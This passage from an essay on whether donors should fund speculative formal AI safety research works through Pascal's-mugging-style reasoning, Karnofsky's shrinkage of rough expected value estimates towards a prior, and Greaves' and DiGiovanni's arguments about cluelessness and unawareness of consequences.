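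When the chance of success is very small, the decision to fund the programme depends much more on how valuable success would be. If the donor counts only the world's present wealth, about a quadrillion dollars, a chance of 1 in 70 million is worth about $14 million, much less than the programme costs. Only a donor who also gives great weight to future generations could justify it, and that donor would have to choose between recklessness and timidity. If the chance is 0.26%, the programme is worth $2.6 trillion by the same measure, so the donor can justify it without counting future generations.

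Across plausible values for the chance that the theory matures, Dewey's estimate implied that HRAD had a 1% to 5% chance of success, and Soares put MIRI's chance above 1%. Anyone who accepts those figures doesn't need to settle the philosophers' dispute. But the comparison with voting and insurance has a weakness, because insurers count fires and election officials count voters, while the programme's odds rest largely on guesses.

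### Pulling weak estimates towards the prior

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for the possibility that he has miscalculated his expected utilities. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had given donors similar advice in an August 2011 post, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*. He argued that a donor should combine any estimate of a charity's value with a prior based on what charities usually achieve, and that the rougher the estimate, the closer the result should be to the prior.

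Suppose the donor's prior is a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean m and standard deviation s. An estimate x has normally distributed errors with standard deviation e. The donor's revised estimate is

(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

This is an average of the prior and the estimate, weighted toward the more precise of the two. Let m be 0, meaning a typical charity, and measure everything in units of s, so that s is 1. If a careful study gives a charity a value of 10 with an error of 1, the revised value is 5. If a rough calculation gives 10 with an error of 10, the revised value is 10/101, or about 0.1. If an equally rough argument gives 1,000 with an error of 1,000, the revised value is about 0.001. When the error is as large as the estimate x, the formula becomes x/(1 + x²), which falls as x rises above 1, so a larger claim should move the donor less.

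By Shulman's comparison with asteroids, the invented programme is worth 2,600 times its cost. If the error in that estimate is as large as the estimate itself, the revised value is about 0.0004, hardly different from a typical charity's.

But this result depends on the bell curve, which makes extreme values almost impossible. With a standard deviation of 1, the chance that a charity's true value exceeds 10 is less than 1 in 10^23. Only extremely precise evidence could persuade a donor with this prior that a charity is exceptional, so the donor is in nearly the same position as the victim in Yudkowsky's burning-sky example.

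Suppose instead that charities differ by *factors*, so that the bell curve applies to the logarithm of their value. Let a typical charity be worth 1, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and let the estimate of 2,600 also be uncertain by a factor of ten. The prior and the estimate then get equal weight on the logarithmic scale, and the middle of the revised range is √2,600, or about 51 times the value of a typical charity. To choose between the two calculations, the donor would need to know how much charities vary, which nobody has measured for attempts to prevent unprecedented catastrophes.

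A donor can also adjust for the same ignorance twice. The programme's starting chance of solving its problems already came from a model of ignorance about their difficulty, so pulling it towards that model would repeat the adjustment. The figures for use and for averting a catastrophe did not come from such a model and may need more correction.

Karnofsky thought his argument counted against a charity that relies on the size of the stakes without a strong argument that it can help. He didn't think it ruled out work on existential risk. A formal programme can answer him with evidence that its method works, but not with a larger estimate of the stakes.

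### When nobody knows whether the effort helps or harms

All these adjustments assume that the effort does more good than harm. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares ways of doing good, released a computer model of charities' cost-effectiveness. In the model, projects against existential risk can raise the risk as well as lower it. When the researchers included a long future, the average over 150,000 random samples was positive on some runs and negative on others. It stabilized only after billions of samples, because a few rare scenarios in which humanity spreads through space hold most of the value. The researchers warned that the projects' expected value might instead be massively negative if they were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would have spread fastest, a connection the model leaves out.

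More computing power can make a noisy average more precise, but it can't supply missing knowledge. In "Cluelessness" (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about consequences. In simple cluelessness, which she doesn't find troubling, there is no more reason to expect the unknown effects to be good than bad, so they cancel out in expectation. For example, helping someone across the road may delay a driver, change when a child is conceived and so change who lives centuries from now. In complex cluelessness, there are real arguments on both sides and no evident way to weigh them. Saving children's lives, for instance, affects population size, which may help or harm later people in ways that researchers can partly describe but can't add up.

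Formal safety research can create the second kind. Dai had described how the mathematics might bring dangerous AI closer. Suppose the evidence shows only that the programme's chance of causing a catastrophe lies between 0.05% and 0.5%. Its net effect is then anywhere from a gain of 0.21 percentage points to a loss of 0.24. Any small advantage would break a tie, but if this programme added another 0.05 points of benefit, the range would run from a gain of 0.26 to a loss of 0.19, and the donor still couldn't tell whether to fund it.

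Anthony DiGiovanni extended the worry in work on *unawareness* published in 2025. People could at least name Dai's worry, but DiGiovanni argues that nobody has thought of many of the consequences that matter, or that people have thought of them only in vague terms such as "AI goes badly". MIRI's history has an example. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through MIRI's Singularity Summit in 2010. A donor who gave to MIRI in 2005 to make AI safer could hardly have listed "helps to launch a leading AI company" among the possible effects, and it is still unclear whether that effect was good or bad.

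One reply is that unforeseen effects are as likely to be good as bad, so the donor can decide based on the foreseen ones. DiGiovanni rejects this because the effects people notice aren't a random sample of all effects. For instance, a donor who has mostly read MIRI's supporters will have heard of more ways the mathematics could help than ways it could do harm.

Another reply is that the argument proves too much. Refusing to fund the mathematics, or funding the campaign or a malaria charity instead, also has unknown effects, so by the same argument the donor has no reason to do any of these either. DiGiovanni accepts something close to this for anyone who judges actions by all their consequences for everyone. Such a donor would have to choose on other grounds, such as duties to people who need help now.

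Some philosophers suggest setting aside the effects we are clueless about and acting on the rest. A donor who cares mainly about people alive today can do this more easily if dangerous AI may arrive within ten or twenty years, because the distant future then matters less to the decision. The donor still has to judge whether the programme would speed up AI, but that question is narrower, and there is some evidence on it, such as whether developers have used earlier results of the same kind, and in which systems.
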